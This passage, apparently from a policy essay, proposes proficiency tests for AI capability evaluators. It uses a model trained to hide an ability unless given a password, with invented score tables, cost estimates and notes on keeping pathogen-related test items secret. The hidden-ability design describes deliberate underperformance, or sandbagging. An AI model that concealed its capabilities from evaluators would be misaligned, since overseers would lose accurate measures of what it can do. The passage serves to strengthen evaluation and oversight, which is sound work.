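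In percentage points, the part of the spread that comes from evaluators' choices is approximately

s_choice² = s_free² − s_fixed²

where s_free and s_fixed are the standard deviations between evaluators in the two arms. This assumes that execution faults are equally common in both arms and unrelated to the choices. Chance variation cancels if it is about the same in each arm.

### Reading the scores

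Suppose that the model with a hidden ability answers 38 per cent of the questions under the fixed protocol and 62 per cent when the organiser adds the password. Invented results for the nine evaluators might look like this:

| Evaluator | Fixed arm (%) | Free arm (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 38 | 39 |
| B | 37 | 41 |
| C | 39 | 60 |
| D | 38 | 40 |
| E | 31 | 37 |
| F | 38 | 61 |
| G | 39 | 58 |
| H | 37 | 42 |
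| I | 38 | 43 |

In the fixed arm, eight of the nine evaluators agree to within two points. Evaluator E probably has a software fault, which should be identifiable from its transcripts. The standard deviation is 2.4 points in the fixed arm and 9.8 in the free arm, so s_choice is about 9.5.

The organiser needs an assigned value to score the fixed arm. If the evaluators' spread equals the standard deviation the organiser considers acceptable, a consensus of nine evaluators is slightly too uncertain for issuing ordinary scores under the chemists' rule. Two teams outside the competition could instead run the protocol independently, check each other's transcripts, including the answers marked correct, and set the value before anyone reports. With an acceptable standard deviation of 2 points, evaluator E has a z score of −3.5. Singapore's first mathematics score in the 2024 exercise would have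 had a z score of about −3, low enough to require an investigation.

The near-perfect agreement in the fixed arm also shows that evaluators can agree on a result that is not a valid measure of the model's ability. Eight evaluators correctly measured what the model does under the protocol, but their figure of 38 per cent is far below the limit of its ability. The free arm has a known answer for this model. If the organiser scores against that answer and accepts a standard deviation of 5 points, evaluators C, F and G have z scores between −0.8 and −0.2, while the other six are at −3.8 or below. Scoring against the median of 42 would have penalised C, F and G for being right.

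This reply to the objection covers only abilities that an organiser knows how to hide. Comparing evaluators cannot show whether a score on 60 agent tasks predicts what a criminal could do with the model. That would need evidence from outside the test, such as studies of people using the model for real work.

The ordinary model has no password, so the free arm has no obvious right answer for it. Evaluators with different purposes may reasonably get different results, and scoring them against each other could punish legitimate choices. The organiser should therefore publish the spread for this model without scoring anyone against the average. It can still check estimates of the most the model can do, because the highest verified score sets a lower limit on that. If evaluator B estimates that no competent team could get the model above 45 per cent, and evaluator F reaches 58 per cent with transcripts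 that show no cheating, then B's estimate was wrong, whatever methods B preferred.

An evaluator might also exceed the password score, since a good scaffold can add to an ability as well as uncover it. The organiser should not count such results as errors, but should check them for leaked answers. Comparing evaluators can't determine how much effort they should make. That depends on whom they are worried about, and a test concerned with misuse by small-time fraudsters would need less effort than one concerned with misuse by a hostile government.

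It takes several rounds to judge how well an individual evaluator detects hidden abilities. Someone who guesses at random whether each of three models is hiding something will be right about all three one time in eight. If nine evaluators guess, at least one will often get all three right. Early rounds should probably also keep participants' names confidential, because hospital laboratories accepted stricter grading more readily when regulators could not use the results against them.

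### Finding participants, and paying for the exercise

Nine participants is a realistic number. Adan and colleagues record that eight of the Network's ten members ran models in at least one of its joint exercises, and OpenAI alone has agreements with four outside assessors. But Adan and colleagues found no published joint exercise after July 2025, so the institutes may be less interested in this work than they were. They also recommend that every participant in joint testing have direct access to the models and lead at least one strand. In the proficiency test, the organiser could pay for computing so that Kenya's institute could run models on the same terms as Singapore's.

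Nine evaluators would still give only a rough estimate of the spread, uncertain by about 25 per cent. If the two arms are treated as independent, the standard deviation in the free arm must be about 2.1 times that in the fixed arm for the difference to be statistically significant. The invented results easily exceed this ratio, but those of a real exercise might not. Fifteen or more participants seems possible if non-profit groups and developers join the government institutes. But many of them use the same software or have worked together, so they would count for fewer than fifteen independent evaluators. Further rounds would give better evidence about the same nine evaluators, but hardly any about those who don't take part. The shortage of independent participants is likely to last for some years.

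Participants who know they are being checked may make a special effort, as hospital staff did with samples they recognised. A limit on person-hours helps a little, but the organiser has to trust evaluators to report their hours honestly. An organiser could do better by copying New York's inspectors, who took portions of samples that laboratories had already tested for patients. The Network advises evaluators to keep complete logs of models' answers and judges' verdicts, so an organiser could choose one of an evaluator's past evaluations and mark the logged answers again. This would show how carefully the evaluator marks answers in its routine work, but not whether it routinely misses abilities that a more determined team would find. For closed models, the developer might also have to agree to the check.

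One round might cost about $750,000:

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators' staff | Nine teams, 280 hours each at $100 an hour | $252,000 |
| Computing | 32,400 scored agent attempts at $1 each, and twice as much again for tuning | $97,000 |
| Organiser | Two person-years at $200,000, to write items, train models and analyse results | $400,000 |

The 280 hours consist of 80 for the fixed arm, 160 for the free arm and 40 for reporting. The 81,000 answers to short questions would add only a few hundred dollars. Staff time makes up most of the cost, so an organiser could afford more repeats but would save little by running fewer. Later rounds could reuse the software but would need new items, because participants will have seen the old ones.

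### Methods that change and tests that must stay secret

Prescribing a protocol may give it more authority than it deserves. In 2025, NIST sought comments on its outline of a standard for AI testing. It avoided prescribing test methods because they were still changing, and asked readers to point out anything not ready for standardisation. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a later NIST draft that helps organisations build their own evaluations instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests. The Network has not yet written its guidance for agents, so an organiser who fixed a protocol for agent tasks now would be doing so before there is any international agreement on how to run them.

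A fixed protocol can reveal whether evaluators can follow instructions even if it is not the best available method. The organiser can announce that the protocol expires after one round, then replace it with whatever worked well in the free arm. For example, if six evaluators missed an ability that three others found with a simple change of prompt, the next protocol can include that change.

The danger grows once money or a licence depends on the results. Evaluators would then have a reason to organise their routine work around the protocol, and a method with a pass mark could displace a better one that has none. An accreditor could reduce this incentive by giving more weight to the free arm, but free-arm scores are harder to defend when an evaluator appeals against a failure. This problem seems to have no complete solution, so an accreditor would have to keep reviewing how much weight the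 free arm gets.

Secret tests pose a different problem, because sending nine organisations a set of questions about making a pathogen more dangerous carries some risk of a leak. AISI reports that Canada's institute argues for as much openness as possible but would withhold such datasets and details of successful jailbreaks.

NIST's new programme, Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), started in July 2026 with image-analysis tasks in quantum science, genomics and public safety (ANSI, 2026). Developers submit their models, and NIST tests them on data it keeps private. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, this should stop developers from training on the test data. Because NIST does all the measuring, AITE compares models rather than evaluators.

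An organiser could adapt the arrangement by keeping the models and the secret items in one secure place and having evaluators send in their software. That would work for the fixed arm, but in the free arm evaluators improve their prompts by reading the model's answers, so they would need cleared staff on site or a harmless tuning set that resembles the real one. A simpler option is to run the whole exercise on a harmless substitute, such as troubleshooting the production of an ordinary vaccine. This would test the same software and much of the same skill. But a model may answer the harmless version of a question and refuse the dangerous one, so success with the substitute would not show that an evaluator can get past the refusals.
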